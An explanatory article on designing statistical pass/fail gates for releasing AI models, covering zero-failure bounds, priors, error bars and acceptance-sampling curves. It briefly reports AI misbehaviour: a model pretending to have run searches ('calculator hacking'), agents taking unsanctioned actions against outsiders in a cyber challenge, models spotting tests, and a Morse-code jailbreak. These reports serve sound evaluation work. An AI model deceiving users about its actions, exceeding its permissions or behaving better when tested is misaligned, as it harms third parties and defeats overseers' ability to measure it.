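# Statistical design of pass/fail safety gates for AI model release

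## What is a safety gate, and what does it count?

A safety gate is a rule for deciding from test results whether to release an AI model or hold it back. The developer sets the rule before testing starts. Developers commonly run many tests before a release, and a gate commits them to act on the results. Designing a gate is largely a statistical problem. A test covers a few thousand cases, but users will later produce many millions, and some of the worst harms are so rare that a test of ordinary size can miss them entirely.

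Suppose a team's safety gate allows a chatbot to be released if a test finds no harmful responses. The team collects one response to each of 3,000 test prompts and finds none that are harmful. The model could still give harmful responses. If it gave one in every 1,000 responses on average, it would pass about 5% of such tests (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497). Whether the team should release the chatbot depends on how much harm it will accept and how large a chance it will take of being wrong.

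Each of the 3,000 runs is a trial, which a human or automated judge marks pass or fail. The failure rate is the probability that a trial fails. Even a single fixed prompt has a failure rate, because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got responses with different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Some of those differences were only between a refusal and a partial answer, and some were noise in the judging. The figures may not carry over to much larger models.

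The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate at which the team would release the model. Statistics cannot determine this rate, because someone has to judge how much harm is acceptable. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a chatbot that answers ten million such prompts a day gives 10,000 harmful responses a day. Suppose the team accepts that rate.

The team's gate can go wrong in two ways. A false pass clears a model whose failure rate is at or above the tolerable rate (the boundary counts as unacceptable by convention, to simplify the arithmetic). A false rejection holds back a model whose rate is below it. With 3,000 trials and no failures allowed, a model exactly at the boundary gets a false pass 4.97% of the time, and worse models get one less often. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the minimum for staying under 5% at 2,995 prompts, so the team has just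 enough. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the tolerable rate, will still show at least one failure in 26% of tests, and the gate will falsely reject it.

The confidence level is 100% minus the false-pass limit, so a gate that passes unacceptable models at most 5% of the time has a 95% confidence level. When a test produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials, here 1 in 1,000.

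95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the released model is acceptable. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), which treats systems that generate and check candidate outputs, distinguishes the probability of releasing a bad candidate from the share of bad candidates among those released. That share depends on the mix of candidates tested. Suppose the same gate tests two batches of 100 models, in which bad models fail once in 1,000 trials and good ones once in 10,000. If 20 models in the first batch are bad, about 1 bad model and 59 good ones pass. If 80 in the second are bad, about 4 bad models and 15 good ones pass, so roughly a fifth of the released models are unacceptable.

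### Why the gate should presume the model unacceptable

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data make it implausible. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the null hypothesis that the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and certify the model only when the test rejects it. Wrongly passing a model is therefore a Type I error, and the test caps the probability of that in advance. Wrongly failing one is a Type II error, which the tester can make rarer by collecting more data.

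The choice of null hypothesis matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the team had run only ten prompts, all with clean results. If it presumes the model is acceptable, nothing in the data contradicts that, and it releases the model. If it presumes the model is unacceptable, it can't reject that presumption, because a model at the tolerable rate would produce ten clean results 99% of the time, and so it doesn't release the model. Presuming the model is acceptable therefore lets a developer make release more likely by testing less, which is a bad property in a safety rule.

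The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, also requires signatories to determine that the risks are acceptable before they proceed. They must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment. The Code lists sample size and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but it does not prescribe a hypothesis test.

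Some written gates are much looser. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for a marketing analytics assistant, which must handle at least 95% of its safety interactions properly. A score below 95% triggers a hold, and a score below 66.5% triggers a rollback. On 3,000 prompts, the 95% threshold would permit 150 failures, though the paper describes it as near-zero tolerance. The 95% refers to the observed pass rate, not to statistical confidence. On a test of 20 interactions, a system that truly fails 10% of the time would meet the threshold 39% of the time.

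Many evaluations instead test whether the new model is worse than the old one. A model can do well on this test and still be unacceptable. If the old model fails 2% of the time and the new one 1.8%, the new one is better but still fails at 18 times the team's tolerable rate of 0.1%. Comparing models can also take many more prompts. At a tolerable rate of 1%, by Kaur's calculation, 299 clean prompts keep the false-pass probability below 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another whose rate is 1%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small test is therefore usually weak evidence about whether the new model is worse.

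Comparing a new model with an older one is legitimate when someone has already established that the older model is acceptable. The EU Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, waives some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is similarly safe or safer than a "safe reference model". Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on capability benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. But a model can qualify as a reference if it was on the market before the chapter's publication, provided the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model is then judged against a baseline that may never have gone through the chapter's full assessment.

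### The failure rate belongs to the whole setup

A model's failure rate depends on how the model is tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a response as a function of the prompt and a configuration, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the temperature and the limit on length. A judge then scores the response 0 or 1. Kaur adds the method of provoking failures and the threat the test is meant to represent, and points out that a tester can change the failure rate through any of these without changing the model. A gate therefore has to specify the model version, system prompt, tools, source of prompts, sampling settings and grading rule, and a pass applies to that combination.

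The testing environment can greatly change the measured rate of misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They used those replies to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would appear after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 20 times as high. The researchers attribute most of that gap to differences between the testing environment and the live product. A team running 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of seeing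 no cases at the lower rate and a 35% chance at the higher one.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test set and judged that complying would clearly violate the policy at issue for only one of them. A high failure rate on such a list is weak evidence of danger. For a gate, it is worse to leave out prompts that would reveal a real danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Testers discovered this only after release, and no number of plain-English prompts would have exposed it.

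Test prompts are also often recognisable as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations and 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the gate doesn't measure the rate that users will experience.

The judge is part of the setup too. When Larsen had two models grade the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose labels changed was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other.

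### What counts as one trial

A failure rate also needs a denominator, which can be the number of responses, prompts, conversations or agent runs. In an agent run, a model works through a task over many steps with tools. For example, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with internet access and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organisations. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, so the failure rate by run is 10 in 122, or 8.2%. Dividing actions by runs gives 0.16, which is an average count per run and cannot be used in a formula that requires each run to be scored as a pass or a fail.

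The 8.2% is also a combined rate for seven models, not the failure rate of any one of them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17, all by Anthropic's Mythos 5, therefore fell in nine runs. If each model had an equal share of the runs, about 17, Mythos 5 would have failed in about half of its runs. A gate for Mythos 5 would need the model's own failure rate and the actual number of its runs.

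Ordinary chat tests have the same problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported 4 problem cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt and scored all 1,640, but they counted failures by prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% (one bad response for each flagged prompt) to 1.2% (all five). Kaur notes that the card does not give the number needed to determine it. The rate per response would be closer to what users experience, because they receive individual responses.

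The tolerable failure rate has to be in the same unit as the trials. Suppose each response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. A conversation of ten responses then has about a 1% chance of containing a failure, and an agent run of 200 steps has about an 18% chance. If failures cluster, as they probably do, fewer conversations and runs are affected. If a team sets its limit at 1 in 1,000 conversations but tests single responses against that number, its gate is about ten times looser than it intended.

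Kaur counts a human expert's whole attack campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred probes, because the expert adjusts each probe to the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. If a team counted every probe as a trial, 30 such campaigns would become 3,000 trials, and the team would believe it had met its standard when it was far short of it.

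### Behaviour gates and dangerous-capability gates

So far a failed trial has meant that the model did something it should not have done, and a successful trial has meant that it acted safely. A gate built on such trials is a behaviour gate. A dangerous-capability gate tests whether the model is able to do something harmful at all, such as breaking into a computer network, so it counts a completed task as a failed trial. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, which are the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

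One test can produce counts of both capability and behaviour. Solving AISI's cyber challenge would be evidence of capability, while the actions against outsiders were behaviour, and an agent could do either without the other.

Refusals show why the two gates need different setups. A refusal to help with an attack is a pass in a behaviour gate, but in a capability gate it is closer to a faulty measurement, because the model may be able to help and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. A team therefore can't reuse its 3,000 refusals as evidence that the model is incapable of helping. Under the EU Code in the Future of Life Institute text, developers should try at least as hard to draw out a capability as the misusers they have in mind would, and should check for refusals and software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is.

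A low capability score is also not enough to predict how a model will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, finds that general capability is largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of models in simulated crimes, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in their tendency to cause excess harm. A behaviour gate might therefore release one of these models and hold back the other, even though a capability gate would barely distinguish them.

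## How many clean trials bound a rare failure rate?

The team's limit, 3 divided by the number of trials, comes from the probability that a model passes every trial. A model that fails with probability p passes one trial with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. (Related prompts break that assumption, as explained in a later section.) A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 3,000 trials about once in 12 trillion attempts, while one that fails once in 10,000 trials would do so 74% of the time. A clean result is therefore very strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but only weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

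Somewhere between those two rates a clean result becomes too unlikely to believe, and testers conventionally draw the line at 5%. Finding the rate at that line takes three steps:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) almost equals −p when p is small. The exact answer is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for 3,000 trials is 0.998 in 1,000. The shortcut stays close to the exact answer even in small samples. For 20 trials, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) gives 15% by the rule of three and 14% by the exact formula. Both approximations raise the bound, so a tester who uses the shortcut errs slightly on the side of caution.

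Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, showed how to compute limits on an underlying proportion from any count in a random sample, and printed charts for planning the sample size. With zero failures, their upper limit is the exact formula above. It is unclear who first simplified it to 3/n. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, credit a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". However, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

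*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand that resembles a model release. Radiologists' standard contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. The upper limit on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. Showing that the new agent is no riskier than the old one would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

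Eypasch and colleagues made the same point to surgeons. They took published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. A limit of 12% corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, and Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such study.

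### Planning the number of trials

To design a gate, a team chooses a tolerable failure rate p and the largest false-pass probability α it will accept. Rearranging the same equation then gives the number of trials needed, n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Tolerable failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
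| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.6, because ln(0.01) ≈ −4.605. Cutting the false-pass limit from 5% to 1% therefore takes only about 54% more trials. The extra trials also make false rejection more likely. A good model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would show at least one failure in 37% of tests with 4,603 trials, compared with 26% of tests with 2,995.

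Halving the upper limit on the failure rate takes twice as many clean trials, whereas halving the error bar on a 50% success rate takes four times as many. Cook points out in *First time seeing a rare event* that the interval after a clean run narrows as 1/n, but an interval around a moderate mix of successes and failures narrows as 1/√n. The last row of the table, a limit of 1 in 100,000, still requires 299,572 clean trials. If each were a ten-minute agent run, they would take 5.7 years of machine time, and for some harms even that failure rate is too high to tolerate.

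The table applies to a gate that allows no failures. One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so a gate that tolerates failures needs more trials from the start.

The table puts the whole 5% on one side because a gate only has to rule out failure rates that are too high. Many statistical programs instead report a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% on each side. After a clean test, the upper limit of that interval is about 3.7/n, or 1.23 in 1,000 for the team's 3,000 trials, so the team would miss its target. With a two-sided interval, it would need 3,688 clean trials.

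The one-sided limit is the right one for a gate, but the team has to choose it before seeing the results. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, once made an exception for particular results. The calculator dropped it in 2007 because the exception reduced coverage below 95% for some true rates. Suppose a tester uses a one-sided limit after a clean test and a two-sided interval after any other. If the true rate is just above 3/n, the bounds miss it in nearly 5% of tests because of clean results alone, and tests with unusually many failures add more misses.

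### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method over many uses. Clopper and Pearson define it as the percentage of repeated samples in which the true proportion lies between the calculated limits. A simulation by Decision Science News used true defect rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, stopped each run just before the first defect, and calculated an upper limit from the clean streak. About 95% of the limits were above the true rate.

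The other 5% came from the longest clean streaks, since a longer streak gives a lower limit. A team with a long clean streak therefore can't tell from the streak alone whether the model is good or the team was lucky. The method guarantees only that, for any given true failure rate, the limit will fall below that rate at most 5% of the time.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate, because it depends on the number of trials as well as on the model. For the same model, 300 clean trials give a limit of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. Drug regulators face the same problem when they use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can put the side effect in too high a frequency category.

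Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the failure rate after n trials without a failure, to be reported alongside the worst-case bound. In their example, a hospital changes how it treats sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients, when the national rate is 1 in 100. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, and they conclude that the change probably helped. But even if the hospital's risk were still 1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such deaths among 50 patients, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

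The formula may be useful for ranking options, but it would make a bad gate. If a team tolerates a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the estimate would reach that level after 400 clean trials. A model that fails at exactly that rate has a 67% chance of completing 400 trials without a failure.

### The Bayesian answer

A release team usually wants to know how probable it is that this particular model is acceptable. Bayesian statistics can answer that, but the team has to start with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The analysis produces a posterior distribution, from which the team can read off a credible interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that a 95% credible interval has a 95% posterior probability of containing the true value, and that people commonly misread confidence intervals as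 having this property.

The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the team weights each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the probability of n clean trials at that rate. Rescaling the weights to total 1 gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which is the Beta(1, n + 1) distribution. The probability that the true rate exceeds x is then (1 − x)^(n+1).

That is nearly the expression this section began with, so the 95% limit is nearly the same, at about 3/(n + 1). After 3,000 clean trials, a team with the uniform prior can say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The posterior mean, 1/(n + 2), is also the probability that the next trial fails, here 1 in 3,002. This result goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century.

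Cook calls 3/n a robust estimate because frequentist and Bayesian methods both produce it. Winkler and colleagues would disagree, since the match depends on an odd assumption, the uniform prior. Few people would hold that prior about a commercial chatbot before testing it, because it gives a 50% chance that the model fails more than half the time and only a 0.1% chance that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

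Other priors that could equally be called neutral give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts extra weight on rates close to 0 and 1. With it, 3,000 clean trials give a 95% limit of about 0.64 in 1,000, and the team could have met its target of 1 in 1,000 with about 1,920 trials. A model that fails at the tolerable rate would pass that shorter test 15% of the time. The choice of prior affects the limit this much because the test produced no failures; with dozens of failures, the two priors would give nearly the same limit.

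An informed prior can change the limit much more. Winkler and colleagues assume that the new contrast agent probably resembles the old one. They choose a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three. They consider this an improvement because it uses what doctors already know about such agents.

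An informed prior is dangerous in a safety gate because it can let a model pass with little or no testing. After n clean trials, a Beta(1, b) prior, where b is 1 or more, gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/(n + b), as though the team had added b − 1 clean trials to a uniform prior. With b = 2,995, the model meets a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000 before anyone has tested it, so a developer who is free to choose the prior can choose one that makes the model pass. If a gate uses an informed prior at all, the prior should rest on documented data, such as an earlier model's results on the same test, and someone other than the developer should judge whether the new model is similar enough for those data to count.

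Winkler and colleagues also object to the rule of three because its pessimistic estimate can make a later calculation too optimistic. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three gives a false-positive rate of 3/13,000, which makes false alarms look common and puts the chance that she had the disorder at about 2%. Their own estimate of 1 in 14,000 raises that chance to 5.3%. A gate avoids this problem because it compares the upper limit directly with the maximum allowed failure rate. A team that uses a failure rate in a further calculation should use the whole posterior, or its average where that is enough.

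People with different priors can still agree on how much a result should change their odds. Kaur compares the probability of a clean result under two failure rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, that probability is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance. With the team's 3,000 trials, the ratio falls to 0.22 and that chance to 18%. A reader who starts with different odds on the higher rate can multiply them by the same ratio.

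### Why the usual error bar fails at zero

Many AI evaluations report a success or failure rate with an error bar from the normal approximation, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve around the true rate. For an observed failure rate r in n trials, the 95% interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). After ten clean trials, r is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper for emergency physicians, notes that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events.

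Bowyer and colleagues put such error bars on a 20-question test of tool use and found that some intervals collapsed and others ran past 0% or 100%. To measure how often the method goes wrong, they drew 100 true success rates at random from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

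That shortfall is an average over all success rates, so it understates the problem for safety gates, which operate at the extreme where the formula does worst. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 trials, about 90% of 100-trial tests will show no failures. The formula then gives an interval of 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate, so its coverage is about 10%.

A larger sample does not necessarily fix this. Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal approximation appropriate for tests with thousands of examples, but with 3,000 trials of the same model, the upper end of the interval still falls below the true failure rate about 20% of the time. This happens when the test records no failures or only one. The approximation needs a reasonable number of failures as well as many trials, and a model that is nearly good enough to release will fail too rarely to provide them.

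For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, a different approximation whose width does not shrink to zero when no failures are observed. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, also treats exact intervals such as Clopper–Pearson as a trade-off, but explains that some regulators insist on them because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

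Clopper–Pearson is a strong choice for a gate that allows no failures. The one-sided Wilson upper limit after a test with no failures is about 2.7/n, so a team using it could stop at 2,703 trials. A model that fails at the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.996% at the 2,995 trials Clopper–Pearson requires. The Clopper–Pearson limit is therefore almost no wider than it needs to be, and the Wilson limit requires fewer trials only because it exceeds the 5% false-pass limit.

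### From a rate to a number of failures

Suppose the team's chatbot passes its 3,000-trial test with no failures and then receives a million requests like the test prompts. If its failure rate were at the upper limit, it would fail about 1,000 times. The mean of the uniform-prior posterior gives 333 failures, and Quigley and colleagues' best estimate gives 133.

A model that passes a test with no failures is very unlikely to stay failure-free over a much longer run. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next m trials are also clean after n clean trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean trials, the probability of another 3,000 is 50%, so a model that has just passed the gate has an even chance of failing a second test of the same size. The probability of a million requests without a failure is 0.3%. A more optimistic prior would raise both probabilities, but it would have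 to be very optimistic to make a million clean requests likely after only 3,000 trials.

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to requests that resemble those tested. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the chatbot handles 50 million conversations a day, of which 50,000 contain such a request, the upper limit is 50 failures a day. Multiplying the rate by all 50 million conversations would give 50,000 failures, a thousand times too many.

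A team can also set the gate by starting from the failure rate it will tolerate and using the same arithmetic to find the number of trials. If it would accept at most ten failures in a million such requests, its tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000, and it needs 299,572 clean trials. With a limit of 1,000 failures in a million, it would need only 2,995.

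## How many failures should a gate allow?

The team's zero-failure gate holds back a model about a quarter of the time even when the model's true failure rate is a tenth of the maximum allowed. Allowing one or two failures would make this mistake rarer but would require more trials.

The Clopper–Pearson bound gives the number of trials. If a model fails c times in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of p at which c or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time. With no failures, that condition is (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With one failure, it gains a term for the probability of exactly one failure, which could fall on any of the n trials:

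(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

In general, the left side is the sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. A statistics program can solve the equation for p.

The team can use the formula before it has results. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying the error rates of machine-learning systems, uses the fact that the upper limit is at or below the target exactly when the same sum, calculated at the target rate, is 5% or less. The team can set p to 1 in 1,000 and find the smallest n that meets this condition for each number of failures.

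| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Highest observed rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 0.21 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 0.32 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 0.39 in 1,000 |

The team has to pick one row before testing, because moving down the table after seeing a failure raises the false-pass probability above 5%.

### The operating characteristic curve

An operating characteristic curve plots the probability that a gate passes a model against the model's true failure rate. Each point comes from the same sum, with the model's true rate as p. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000 and the gate allows three failures in 7,752 trials, the model will have no failures in 2.1% of tests, one in 8.0%, two in 15.6% and three in 20.1%, so it passes about 46% of the time.

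| True failure rate | 0 allowed in 2,995 | 1 allowed in 4,742 | 2 allowed in 6,294 | 3 allowed in 7,752 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 47% | 67% | 79% | 87% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.25% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

All four gates give the same protection against passing a model that fails at the tolerable rate, but the longer tests distinguish good models from bad ones more reliably. If the team expects its models to fail about once in 10,000 trials, allowing one failure instead of none cuts false rejections from 26% to 8%.

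Models closer to the limit need many more trials to pass reliably. A model with half the allowed failure rate fails even the three-failure gate more than half the time. To pass it 90% of the time, the team would need to run about 25,500 trials and allow 17 failures. That may be practical for single chat responses, but agent runs of ten minutes each would take 177 days of machine time, compared with 21 days for the zero-failure gate.

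### What factories learned about the two risks

These curves come from acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a sample from a batch of goods and then accepts or rejects the whole batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, traces the method's first use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet because testing used them up, but shipping them all untested could have led to malfunctions in battle.

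An inspector's plan has the same two numbers as the team's gate, a sample size and a maximum number of defects. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* bases the choice of these numbers on two defect rates. The acceptable quality level is a rate at which the plan should usually accept a batch, and the lot tolerance percent defective is a higher rate at which it should usually reject one. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch at the acceptable level, and the consumer's risk is that of accepting a batch at the higher rate. NIST gives typical values of 1% to 20% for each risk.

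For the team, the consumer's risk is the chance of passing a model that fails 1 time in 1,000, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a model with whatever lower failure rate the team wants to pass reliably. If it chooses 1 in 10,000, the three-failure gate has a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of just under 1%. The Type I and Type II labels are reversed in acceptance sampling, however, because it presumes that a batch is good. A Type I error there is a false rejection, which harms the producer, not the public.

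Many testers set only one of the two levels, a practice Truett (2013) criticises in US defence testing in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*. Suppose a system must succeed 90% of the time, and the test allows one failure in 50 trials. A system that only just misses the requirement passes about 3.4% of the time, which protects the buyer. But a system that succeeds 95% of the time, and so fails half as often as the requirement permits, passes only 27.9% of the time. Allowing two failures raises that to 54.1%, but the borderline system then passes 11.2% of the time. Truett recommends deciding both what should pass and what should fail, then finding a test that separates them. An AI developer that sets only a tolerable rate could find, after paying for the test, that its gate rejects most of the models it wants to release.

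Acceptance sampling also measures how many defects get through. Some factories inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones, so defects remain only in accepted batches. The average outgoing defect rate is then roughly the incoming rate multiplied by the probability of acceptance. The same product is useful for AI models, because a model that the developer holds back causes no failures in use. For a zero-failure gate, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that the product is always below 1/(e × n), where e is about 2.718. With n = 2,995 trials, this limit is 0.12 in 1,000.

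The corresponding maximum for the three-failure gate is 0.25 in 1,000, about twice as high, because it passes more models with moderate failure rates. A team that accepts any rate below 1 in 1,000 can ignore this difference, but one that wants as few failures as possible has a reason to prefer the stricter gate, despite its false rejections.

### Observed rates and confidence bounds

A simpler gate compares the observed failure rate with the tolerable rate without accounting for sampling error. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would allow three failures in 3,000 trials. A model exactly at the limit would pass 65% of the time, and one that fails twice as often would pass 15% of the time. A larger test does not fix the problem for a model at the limit, which would still pass 55% of the time with 30 failures allowed in 30,000 trials.

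A gate on the confidence bound passes a model only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is no higher than the tolerable rate, so it allows no failures in 3,000 trials. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, applies the same rule to success rates, passing an agent only if the lower confidence limit reaches the threshold.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The paper tests how often a system that reads written engineering requirements releases wrong sensor settings. The verdict is "supported" if the upper confidence limit on that rate is at or below 5%, "refuted" if the lower confidence limit is above 5%, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Applied to the team's 3,000 trials and its maximum failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this rule gives "supported" for no failures, "inconclusive" for one to six and "refuted" for seven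 or more. The team would hold the model back if the verdict were "inconclusive" or "refuted", but it would know whether it lacked evidence or had a model that fails too often.

İşcan's system released 83 plans in the main test and none was wrong, which gives an upper limit of 3.54% on the rate of wrong releases. Outside that benchmark, it then released 146 plans, one of which was wrong. This gives an upper limit of about 3.2%, which would also have met the 5% standard if the releases were independent. The wrong release was statistically unsurprising, because the first result did not show that the system makes no mistakes.

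Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, simulated two gates for deciding whether a new version of a document-search assistant can replace the old one. The first, an observed-rate gate, promotes the new version if its pass rate is no more than 3 percentage points below the old one's. The second accounts for uncertainty by calculating the Bayesian probability that the new version is more than 3 points worse. It promotes the new version if that probability is below 40%, blocks it at 80% or above, and otherwise refers the decision to a person.

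The simulated tests had 20 to 200 cases, with 1,000 repetitions at each size. When the new version was really 5 points worse, the observed-rate gate promoted it 29–42% of the time and the Bayesian gate 22–35%. With 200 cases, the observed-rate gate promoted 82% of unchanged versions and the Bayesian gate 76%. Both promoted more than 99% of versions that were 5 points better.

The improvement is small because a 40% cutoff is lenient. Zeloni and colleagues also tried a cutoff of 50%, which promoted 30–44% of the worse versions, about as many as the observed-rate gate. The two gates make nearly the same decisions because the probability that the true drop exceeds 3 points passes 50% at roughly the point where the observed drop passes 3 points. A cutoff of 5% would be closer to a 95% confidence standard. By a normal approximation, with 200 cases it would promote only 1–2% of the worse versions,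 but also only about a fifth of the unchanged ones and five-sixths of the better ones. Calculating the uncertainty does little for safety unless the gate also requires strong evidence, which takes more than 200 cases.

### How much one failure should count

A failure that doesn't settle the decision should still change the team's estimate of how likely the model is to be unsafe. The team can also use Kaur's comparison of two failure rates, 1 in 1,000 (unsafe) and 1 in 2,000 (safe), to measure that change. The likelihood ratio is a result's probability at the unsafe rate divided by its probability at the safe rate, so a ratio above 1 is evidence that the model is unsafe.

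One failure among 520 prompts doubles the likelihood ratio, from 0.77 for a clean result to 1.54, because a failure is twice as likely at the unsafe rate as at the safe rate and the 519 clean responses still count in the model's favour. The result with one failure is therefore stronger evidence than the clean result. It carries 0.625 bits and the clean result 0.375, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

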